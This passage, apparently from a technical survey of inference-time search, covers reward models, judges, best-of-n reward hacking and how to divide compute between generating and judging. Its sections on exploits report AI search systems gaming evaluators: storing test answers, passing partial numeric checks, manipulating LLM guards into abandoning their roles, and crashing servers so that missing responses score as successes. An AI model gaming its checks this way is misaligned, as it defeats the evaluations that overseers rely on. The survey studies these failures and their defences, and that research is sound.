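Subjective goals can also conflict. When asked how to post a tweet that appears to come from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness explained how, while one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, using a separate reward model for each goal and weighting them equally, warned against impersonation and suggested a parody account. The user or developer can change the weights for each request. *UniARM* (2026) aims to handle several goals with a single reward model, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)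 calculates the weight on safety from a required limit instead of setting it by hand.

Some generative judges first write a list of criteria, called a rubric. One method turns a request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply stays within the requested length. This makes a score easier to inspect. Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric can leave out an important requirement, and then even a careful assessment gives a misleading score.

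Progress on these tasks is also hard to measure, because researchers usually have another language model compare the replies. Khanov and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 agreed with human ratings of quality more than 80% of the time. If the judge and the reward model both favor a trait that people do not, such as greater length, the comparison will count it as an improvement.

### Unfamiliar problems

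Learned reward models often do worse on problems unlike those they trained on. In the study by Cinquin and colleagues, scores matched correctness more closely on GSM8K and MATH, which were in the training data, than on the other benchmarks. This gap held for scores given within about 30 steps of the end of a solution. Further back, the scores carried little information on any benchmark.

Harder problems have a similar effect. The rollout-trained model of Zhang and colleagues had an F1 score of 74.0 for finding errors in GSM8K solutions, but 19.8 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The score of the model trained on human labels fell less, from 68.2 to 44.3, even though all its labels came from MATH. One reason may be that rollouts on very hard problems mostly fail, so the labels reflect the generator's limits more than the quality of the step.

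Generative judges seem to transfer better. In Khalifa and colleagues' physics test, the ordinary process model got substantially worse when choosing among 32 answers, while ThinkPRM did not. Liu and colleagues find that a model's skill as a generative judge is closely related to its ability to solve problems, especially in mathematics and programming. Better base models should therefore make better judges, but a judge is least reliable on problems it could not solve itself.

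### Benchmarks for reward models

The benchmarks RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench test judgements of complete answers, while ProcessBench tests judgements of steps. More specialised benchmarks cover code, long documents and answers based on retrieved sources. RubricBench tests judges that work from explicit criteria.

A high score on such a benchmark does not guarantee good results in a search, as the reversed order in Zhang and colleagues' comparison showed. Judging models only by best-of-n also has a drawback. Several existing process models often gave their lowest step score to the final step, which suggests that they had partly turned into outcome models.

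Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model in the procedure that will use it and on unfamiliar problems. For beam search, this means measuring how well its scores rank unfinished answers from the generator it will guide.

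## How stronger search exploits errors in the reward

A reward can score nearly every answer accurately and still lead a search to a bad one. The search returns the answer with the highest score, which may be a good answer or one that the reward overrates. Generating more candidates makes both kinds more likely to appear.

### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction. The highest bidder wins but has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the more candidates best-of-n compares, the more likely the top score is to overstate the quality of the answer.

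An overestimate does not always make the chosen answer worse. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, and the reward adds a random error with the same spread. The top-scoring candidate of 10 then scores 2.2 standard deviations above the average answer, and the top-scoring candidate of 100 scores 3.5 above it. In both cases, half of that gain is better quality and the other half is error, so the answers still improve as $n$ grows.

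More search does harm when the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. For all other answers, the reward equals the true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then gives these results:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is a worthless answer with the top score | Average reward of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
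|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

True quality peaks at 31 candidates and then falls sharply, while the reward keeps rising. Testing the reward beforehand on 300 random answers would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 74% chance that none of them would be a worthless answer with the top score.

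False positives in a pass/fail check limit how much search can improve the results, but they don't make the results collapse as the number of samples $n$ grows. Errors in a graded reward can cause a collapse, because a larger $n$ keeps moving the choice toward the extreme scores.

### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

The KL divergence measures how strongly a search has selected. For best-of-n, it depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile, the share of the generator's answers with a lower reward. The generator's own answers are spread evenly over $u$, while the best of $n$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

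$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This value is exact if no two answers have the same reward, and an upper bound otherwise. It is 1.4 for $n=10$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ adds only about 2.3.

A search can fail completely even when its KL divergence is modest. If it always returned the worthless one-in-1,000 answers, its KL divergence would be $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9. A limit on KL divergence rules this out only if it is below 6.9, and a limit that low also restricts how far the search can improve good answers.

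Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in an influential early paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. This lets researchers score every selected answer with both models and see where the gold reward stops rising. Later experiments, including those of Khalaf and colleagues, use the same design.

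### When the true reward turns

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any search method in which increasing a setting, such as $n$, raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value of the setting beyond which the average true reward is always lower than at that value, while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold, which is 31 in the table above.

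They also give a theorem about the possible shapes of the true-reward curve. It makes three main assumptions:

- Every answer has a different proxy reward, and percentiles replace the raw scores, so the generator's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The true reward has an upper and a lower limit.
- A stronger setting always favours higher proxy scores. For any two scores, it makes the higher one more likely relative to the lower one, and the relative change in probability increases steadily with the score.

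Best-of-n meets the last condition. It is $1.5^{n-1}$ times as likely to return an answer at the 90th percentile as one at the 60th, or 1.5 times for $n=2$ and 38 times for $n=10$.

According to the theorem, the average true reward then either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This gives four possible curves, depending on how the true reward changes from the lowest proxy scores to the highest:

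| True reward from low to high proxy scores | True reward as the search gets stronger | Name |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | monotonic improvement |
| rises, then falls | rises, then falls | reward hacking |
| falls, then rises | falls, then rises | reward grokking |
| falls | falls | immediate decline |

The theorem is too general as stated, because it covers every bounded true reward. Suppose answers are correct if their proxy scores lie between the 30th and 60th percentiles or above the 95th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 35% of the time with one candidate, 37% with two, 30% with five and 92% with fifty, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward turns at most once between the lowest and highest proxy scores. If the true reward peaks among low proxy scores, the turn can come too early to see, because even the second candidate can make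 the result worse.

Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment with 60,000 responses to a single summarisation request. They left the proxy accurate for most responses but reversed its relationship with the true reward among the highest scores. As expected, the true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. Some runs with proxy models trained on a gold model's preferences showed the same pattern. In others, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and it was best not to search at all.

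### Guided search against repeated sampling

Errors in the reward can also make a search discard good candidates. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared independent sampling with step-level beam search guided by either a value model or a process reward model. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and tested on GSM8K and MATH.

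Beam search kept $b$ prefixes per round and tried eight next steps for each. Its $b$ finished solutions were compared with $b$ independent ones on coverage. This comparison favours beam search, which generates about eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions.

With a single solution, guided search was clearly ahead, and on GSM8K the process model raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points. But repeated sampling was ahead by the 16th solution and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

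The next table shows DeepSeekMath's results by difficulty, from the easiest MATH problems (level 1) to the hardest (level 5). Each number is the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. For the "unseen" rows, Yu and colleagues left the tested level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
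|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value model, the loss at 32 solutions grows with each level and is larger on unfamiliar problems. The process model follows the same pattern less regularly, with slightly smaller losses at level 5 than at level 4. Its training data, from Math-Shepherd, contained noisy and missing labels, which may explain why it did worse than the value model overall.

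Yu and colleagues then looked for the cause in searches guided by the value model, with eight beams and 64 candidates per round. They completed each prefix 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They classed a failed search as a selection failure if valid prefixes were available in some round but the search kept none, and as a generation failure if the generator produced no valid prefix in some round.

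Selection errors caused 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems, and were most common when few candidates were valid. With 256 candidates for the first step, more problems had a valid candidate, but the models' success at picking one barely improved and sometimes fell.

Many prefixes that count as valid under this definition rarely succeed. In some of the selection failures, the search therefore probably dropped a prefix that was unlikely to succeed, which might be reasonable with a small budget.

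When there are several solutions, coverage matches the accuracy of one returned answer only if a reliable check can pick out the correct solution. These results therefore do not show that guided search returns worse single answers. Guided search did better with a single solution, where the two measures are the same.

### A decline caused by the search rule

Accuracy can fall with a larger budget even when the main fault lies in how the search uses its scores. Ugadiarov and colleagues studied a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A fine-tuned Llama2-7B wrote the steps, and a value model scored the prefixes. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the standard version of this search fell to 53.6% at the largest budget, 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. Best-of-32 reached about the same accuracy with 3,500 tokens.

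In the failed searches, the standard method used most of its budget on a few steps and hardly explored the others. It also chose the next step by visit count, so a step visited often early on was hard to overtake. Larger budgets made this imbalance worse.

Their alternative, ReSCALE, changes the selection rule but keeps the same generator and value model. It uses sequential halving at the root of the tree. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, for example, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four two simulations each, drops half again, and gives the last two four each. Because the surviving candidates share each round equally, the search cannot use all its simulations on an early favourite. ReSCALE also adds random Gumbel noise to the generator's log-probabilities to vary which steps it considers.

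| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, standard | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The change removed the decline on both tasks. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Its score fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 points without the noise.

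A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the reward model has reached its limit. However, the experiment covers only two tasks, one small generator and budgets up to 18,000 tokens. ReSCALE relies on the same value model, so at a larger budget it could still favor an answer that this model consistently overrates.

### Exploits of tests and constraints

A test suite accepts any program that produces the expected outputs, so a search can pass it with a program that stores test answers instead of computing them. The median program did this for nine of the ten tests. Independent samples rarely contain such programs unless the generator tends to write them. A search that repeatedly edits its best program can build one gradually, because each stored answer raises the score.

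Georgiev and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an $n\times n$ grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. They prompted AlphaEvolve to find a construction that works for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but the one they examined on other sizes gave inconsistent results. The best construction for all sizes differs from the one that works for perfect squares, and finding it would not have raised the score.

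With logical constraints, search can produce text that is valid but useless. An empty text satisfies any formula that only forbids words, and a list of the required words satisfies a formula that only requires words. An incomplete constrainer has the opposite fault of rejecting text it should accept.

Searching for the most probable valid text can exploit a gap in a grammar more often than sampling does. Suppose a grammar for customer records also accepts the empty record `{}`, and the generator writes the empty record 1% of the time. A full record has 100 tokens, and even the most probable one has an average token probability of 95%, so its total probability is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. Ordinary sampling returns the empty record about once in 100 attempts, while a search that finds the highest total probability returns it every time. Requiring certain fields to be present and non-empty would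 remove this exploit.

### Bugs in evaluators

Evolutionary searches run an evaluator on thousands of programs, which gives them many chances to find a bug in it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited numerical checks that covered only part of a requirement. For example, an evaluator that should confirm a function is positive everywhere may test it only at certain points, so a function that dips below zero between those points would pass.

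They closed some of these loopholes when they designed the problems. To count how many points lie exactly on lines, they used whole-number coordinates and rational slopes, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers and so cannot confirm an exact match. In a problem about convex polygons, they gave the worst score to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points almost in a line. Such safeguards can also exclude valid solutions, since some arrangements of points and lines don't fit on a whole-number grid.

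Using a language model inside an evaluator created another weakness. In one game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model with access to it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model's replies accidentally revealed the function. The researchers stopped this leak by restricting the replies to yes or no. However, the model still often answered wrongly.

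In a logic puzzle, cheap models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it won only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the questions. Later programs reached the maximum of $110 by manipulating the models into abandoning their roles, rather than by solving the puzzle as intended.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a similar problem in algebraic geometry. The aim was to help prove that a step-by-step procedure for simplifying singular points ends, by finding a formula whose value keeps falling as the procedure runs. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve exploited information that revealed how much time had passed, such as the number of components created so far. A formula that counts down with time would score well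 without explaining why the procedure must end. Bérczi then limited the inputs and required the program to always give the same output for the same input.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from Google DeepMind's use of AlphaEvolve for safety research. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some of the evolved solutions exploited this by crashing the servers that were supposed to respond. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem.

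### Surface features and learned models

A bug in an evaluator usually has a definite fix once someone finds it. The weaknesses of a learned reward model are harder to list, because they come from patterns in its training data. If good answers in that data tend to be long and neatly laid out, the model may reward length and layout in wrong answers too.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example of how reward errors affect best-of-n. A GSM8K question says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 worked through four numbered steps but took half of David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it answered 50. It also ignored the required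 answer format.

For another question, the model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted response 976th out of 1,000. With few candidates, best-of-n might never have sampled the long wrong answer to the first question. As $n$ grows, it samples more elaborate responses of this kind.

### Softer selection

A search can reduce the damage by not always taking the highest-scoring candidates. Yu and colleagues tried this in beam search by sampling prefixes with probabilities proportional to $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is the value model's score and $T$ is a temperature. They measured how often the search kept at least one valid prefix when there was one. With DeepSeekMath, this rate rose by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH and 5.3 to 11.8 on the unseen levels.

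On MATH, the highest temperature, $T=10$, worked best. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the top candidate is at most 11% more likely to be chosen than the bottom one at this temperature, so selection is almost random. Keeping a varied set of prefixes apparently mattered more here than following the value model's ranking. The experiment tested only single rounds of selection, so it does not show how many more problems a complete search would solve.

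They also tried completing each prefix once and using the value model's score for the finished solution instead of its score for the prefix. This raised the same measure by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Mixing the two scores worked less well and slightly lowered the result on MATH.

For finished answers, soft best-of-n does something similar by choosing each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. In the example with worthless answers that get the top score, best-of-1,000 returns one of them 63% of the time. Soft best-of-n with 1,000 candidates and $\lambda=30$ returns one only about 3% of the time, and average true quality rises from 0.37 to 0.94. But ordinary best-of-31 achieves the same, so the extra candidates bring no benefit in this example.

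### Choosing the amount of search with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, estimates how strongly to search. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and looks for the point where stronger selection stops improving the average true reward. For best-of-n, this means solving

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

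where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. In the example, the solution is 31.1, which rounds to the peak in the table. For soft best-of-n, the method looks for the $\lambda$ at which the proxy percentile and the true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the search returns. Below that value, a higher score still tends to mean a better answer.

In the experiment with 60,000 responses, soft best-of-n with the tuned $\lambda$ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true reward when there were about 50 or more candidates. The proxy in that comparison was wrong only for the top 5% of responses. With the trained proxy models, tuning $\lambda$ reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall.

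HedgeTune needs true rewards only once, for calibration. Developers can get them from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to use in every search. The calibration sample has to be large enough to include the errors that matter. If one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such answers, and HedgeTune would then recommend far too much search. The chosen setting may also be wrong for requests unlike those in the sample.

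### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another defence lowers the score of answers on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block call their version caution. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the generator. If the predictor does badly on a new answer, that answer probably differs from the typical ones. The adjusted score is

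$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$, $T$ gives the reward model's activations and $P$ the predictor's attempt to match them. Training the predictor requires requests and generated answers, but no labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 candidates. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions, so MATH-500 tested it on harder mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard on mostly different kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the best accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512.

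| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and improved the best result. On the other two benchmarks, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical answer, was more accurate than using the reward in any form tested. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answers with the highest reward among 512 candidates were almost never right.

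Part of the gain may come from penalising bad formatting, which is useful but doesn't require recognising faulty reasoning. The predictor learned from answers that mostly followed the required format, and in the laundry example the penalty moved the badly formatted wrong answer from first place to 996th. A common mistake in the usual format would receive little penalty, and a correct answer that used an unusual method could receive a large one.

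Larger predictors matched the activations better but gave lower final accuracy, probably because they could also reproduce the activations for unusual answers. The choice of target also mattered. When the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

An earlier approach keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the generator's. According to Yu, Wu and Block, this prevents accuracy from falling as the number of candidates grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. The approach treats good unusual answers the same as bad ones.

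### Checks that the search does not see

A held-out check is a test or measurement that the search never uses to choose between candidates. If the reward rises while the held-out result stays flat or falls, the search may be exploiting an error in the reward. Kramár and colleagues recommend comparing the reward with the held-out result on a small run first, then fixing the evaluator before running a larger search.

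This comparison also reveals gains that come from chance. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs in a search for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Some of the early improvement came from random starting conditions that happened to suit the validation data, and the final designs' gains were smaller on the test data than in the search scores. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times with different random starts. The search still closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best one known.

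Held-out cases can also show that a perfect score comes from weak tests. Bérczi added difficult cases whenever a formula passed too easily. One formula had no violations on the 71 test cases, but a counterexample then disproved a conjecture based on it. Bérczi extended the tests to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and a new search found another formula with no violations. Because the counterexamples were now part of the score, they were no longer held out, and testing whether the new formula works beyond those 100 cases would require new ones.

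## Dividing the compute between generating and judging

A more accurate judge makes fewer errors that a search can exploit, but it usually needs more compute, so with a fixed total the search can generate fewer candidates. Judging can easily use more compute than generating, and comparing methods only by their number of candidates leaves this out.

### Adding up the cost

A language model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ operations for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Wei and colleagues use this to estimate the cost of a search:

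$$C\approx 2P_gT_g+2P_jT_j+C_{\text{check}}$$

Here $P_g$ and $P_j$ are the parameter counts of the generator and the judge, $T_g$ and $T_j$ are the numbers of tokens each processes over the whole search, and $C_{\text{check}}$ is the compute used by external programs such as unit tests. The estimate is rough because it ignores the extra compute per token in long texts.

Suppose a generator with seven billion parameters writes answers of 1,000 tokens. Each answer takes $2\times7\times10^9\times1{,}000=1.4\times10^{13}$ operations. A scorer of the same size takes the same number of operations to read the answer and return a number. A judge of the same size that reads the answer and then writes a 3,000-token assessment processes 4,000 tokens, which takes $5.6\times10^{13}$ operations.

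| How the search chooses | Operations per answer, including judging | Share spent on judging | Answers for $1.12\times10^{15}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $1.4\times10^{13}$ | 0% | 80 |
| Scorer | $2.8\times10^{13}$ | 50% | 40 |
| Written judge | $7.0\times10^{13}$ | 80% | 16 |

The judge that Khalifa and colleagues trained typically generated 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per assessment. The same budget would cover 26 answers at 1,000 tokens per assessment and 11 at 5,000.

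A full count of compute includes every call to a model. In the evolutionary searches of Oved and colleagues, each new program took 1.3 to 1.8 calls on average, because of retries and because some methods make extra calls to steer the search.

### How often the search calls each reward

The example assumes one judgement per finished answer, but some rewards run much more often. Rewards also differ in how much preparation they require from developers before the first search.

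| Reward | Usual frequency | Cost during the search | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | once per program | running the program | writing tests for each new task |
| Grammar | every token | ordinary processor time | writing a grammar for each language |
| Agreement | once per request | comparing the answers | none |
| Outcome reward model | once per answer | reading the answer | labelling answers and training |
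| Process reward model | once per step | reading the new step | labelling steps and training |
| Written judge | once per answer or step | reading and writing | none if prompted, otherwise labels and training |

A process reward model can waste a lot of compute if it rereads the whole answer so far each time it scores a step. For an answer with ten steps of 100 tokens, it would read 100 tokens, then 200, and so on, for a total of 5,500. If the software stores the model's internal results for the earlier steps, the total falls to 1,000. A judge that writes out its assessments would still have to generate a new one at every step. At 3,000 tokens each, ten assessments would take 30 times as many tokens as the answer itself.

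The one-off work of setting up a reward matters less the more often the reward is used. A grammar works for every request in its language, whereas unit tests usually help with only one task. Labelling steps with rollouts can take about 1,200 completions per training question, as described earlier. For 10,000 questions and 500-token completions from the same generator, that is about $8.4\times10^{19}$ operations, the same as 75,000 searches with the budget above.

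### Waiting time

Two methods that use the same number of operations can make a user wait for different lengths of time, because a model can read all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to write tokens one after another. If the hardware can process all candidates in parallel, the scorer in the example adds little delay, while the judge that writes out its assessment makes the wait about four times as long.

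Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among shorter ones, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. For the same number of tokens, the long chain was more accurate. But the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because the model could write the shorter chains in parallel. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises existing methods for minimising computation without considering how the whole system performs.

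### When a better judge is worth fewer candidates

In the example, switching from the scorer to the written judge reduces the number of candidates from 40 to 16. The earlier formula for repeated sampling shows when this is worthwhile, in a version that Iyengar gives for judges that also reject some correct answers. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and $f$ of wrong ones, the search succeeds with probability

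$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=tp+f(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the generator's answers that are correct. Suppose both judges accept 90% of correct answers and differ only in how many wrong ones they accept:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted by scorer | Wrong answers accepted by written judge | Success with 40 answers and scorer | Success with 16 answers and written judge |
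|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 48% |
| 1% | 30% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% | 82% | 74% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 22% | 13% |

In the first two rows, the scorer's low precision limits the result, so the better judge does much better. In the last two rows, the scorer is already accurate, and the judge's better judgement doesn't make up for having 24 fewer candidates. When only 1% of answers are correct, 16 candidates include a correct one 15% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not match the scorer's 22%.

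### Written judgements against majority voting

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared written judgements with majority voting. The same model, or a version of it trained to judge, both solved the problems and assessed the solutions. For $S$ solutions with $V$ assessments each, they measured the cost as

$$C=S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of an assessment relative to a solution. It was 2 for the trained judges. The formula leaves out the cost of reading the solutions, so it slightly favours judging.

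With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 MATH problems, a trained judge that assessed each solution 32 times matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each solution then cost 65 times as much as one without assessments. When the researchers compared equal amounts of compute, voting was better on small budgets with every model they tried:

| Model | Problems | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed to beat the best vote |
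|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for a gain of 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge | MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

Judging becomes worthwhile once voting on more solutions stops improving results, which happened at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B. Judging helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where correct answers are often too rare to win a vote, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. Improving the judge through training reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of up to 16. The study did not cover scorers that return only a number, or tasks such as essay writing, where voting is impossible.

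Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget $C$ as it grows. The best number of solutions rose in proportion to $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of assessments per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, a search should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and assess each about 2.5 times as often. Although the number of solutions grows faster, most of the compute still goes to judging. With $\lambda=2$, one assessment per solution uses two thirds of the budget, and four use 89%.

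### Judges that share mistakes

Repeated assessments help less when judges accept the same wrong answers. To study this, Iyengar had eight language models judge solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the share of correct MATH-500 answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. This reduced precision because acceptance rose by a larger factor for wrong answers than for correct ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidates per question, this improved the final result by 4.8 percentage points.

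That improvement ignores the cost of the extra calls. In a second comparison, Iyengar fixed the total budget and priced each judge call at the same cost as a new answer. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost compared with the best division found in hindsight:

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
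| Growth rates from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Plan based on a labelled trial | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The last rule, Iyengar's own method, measures the errors of the generator and the judges on a sample of tasks with known answers, then calculates the best division for new tasks. Across all the experiments, which included code and software repair, every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Measuring the errors is a one-off step that typically requires generating 8 to 64 answers per task, plus obtaining the labels.

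Developers also need to repeat the trial when they change the generator. As described earlier, wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. Similarly, with a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. Unit tests have no passing score to adjust, so developers have to add or improve tests instead.

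### The advice to spend 20% to 30% on judging

Wei and colleagues write that spending roughly 20% to 30% of inference compute on evaluation gives robust gains across studies. They cite no study for this figure, and the experiments above give little reason to treat it as a general rule.

The judge's share of the compute depends heavily on its size relative to the generator's. With a seven-billion-parameter generator, a scorer that reads each answer once would need between 1.75 and 3 billion parameters to use 20% to 30% of the compute. A seven-billion-parameter scorer would use 50% with that generator but only 9% with a 70-billion-parameter one, though these percentages don't measure whether the scorer is accurate enough.

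The best share of compute for judging also varies. Majority voting uses no model for judging, and Singhi and colleagues found it best on small budgets. In Iyengar's comparison, even a single judge call per answer took half the budget, and on GPQA more calls were worth the extra compute. A better guide than a fixed share is whether the next unit of compute would improve the result more by adding a candidate or by adding a judgement.

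### A cheap score before an expensive check

A search can combine a cheap score for every candidate with an expensive check for the most promising. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out which candidates to check when the aim is to find one that passes at the lowest expected cost. Let $c$ be the cost of generating and scoring an answer, $v$ the cost of the check, and $h(R)$ the chance that an answer with score $R$ passes. The search should check an answer only if $h(R)$ is above the threshold $\tau$ that solves

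$$v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(R)-\tau,\,0)\big]=\tau c$$

The expected total compute is then $v/\tau$. Suppose generating an answer takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One in five answers gets a high score, and these pass half the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. The threshold is one third, so the search should check only high-scoring answers, which takes 30 units on average. Checking every answer would take about 79. If a check took only 0.1 units, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%, and checking everything would be best.

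In practice these probabilities are unknown, so Dughmi and colleagues designed ADAP, which works in rounds with growing budgets. Each round generates new answers, ranks all unchecked answers by score and checks the best ones. The search stops when an answer passes. This works if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring ones.

ADAP was tested on competition mathematics and programming problems for which the generator had produced at least one correct answer. The tests assumed that checking an answer took ten times as much compute as generating one. The most efficient fixed plan that solved every problem used 2.9 times as much compute as ADAP on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. When the best fixed plan was given the same average compute as ADAP, it succeeded in 74% of the mathematics trials and 88% of the programming trials. ADAP would run forever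 on a problem it cannot solve, so a real system also needs a compute limit.

### Stopping weak candidates early

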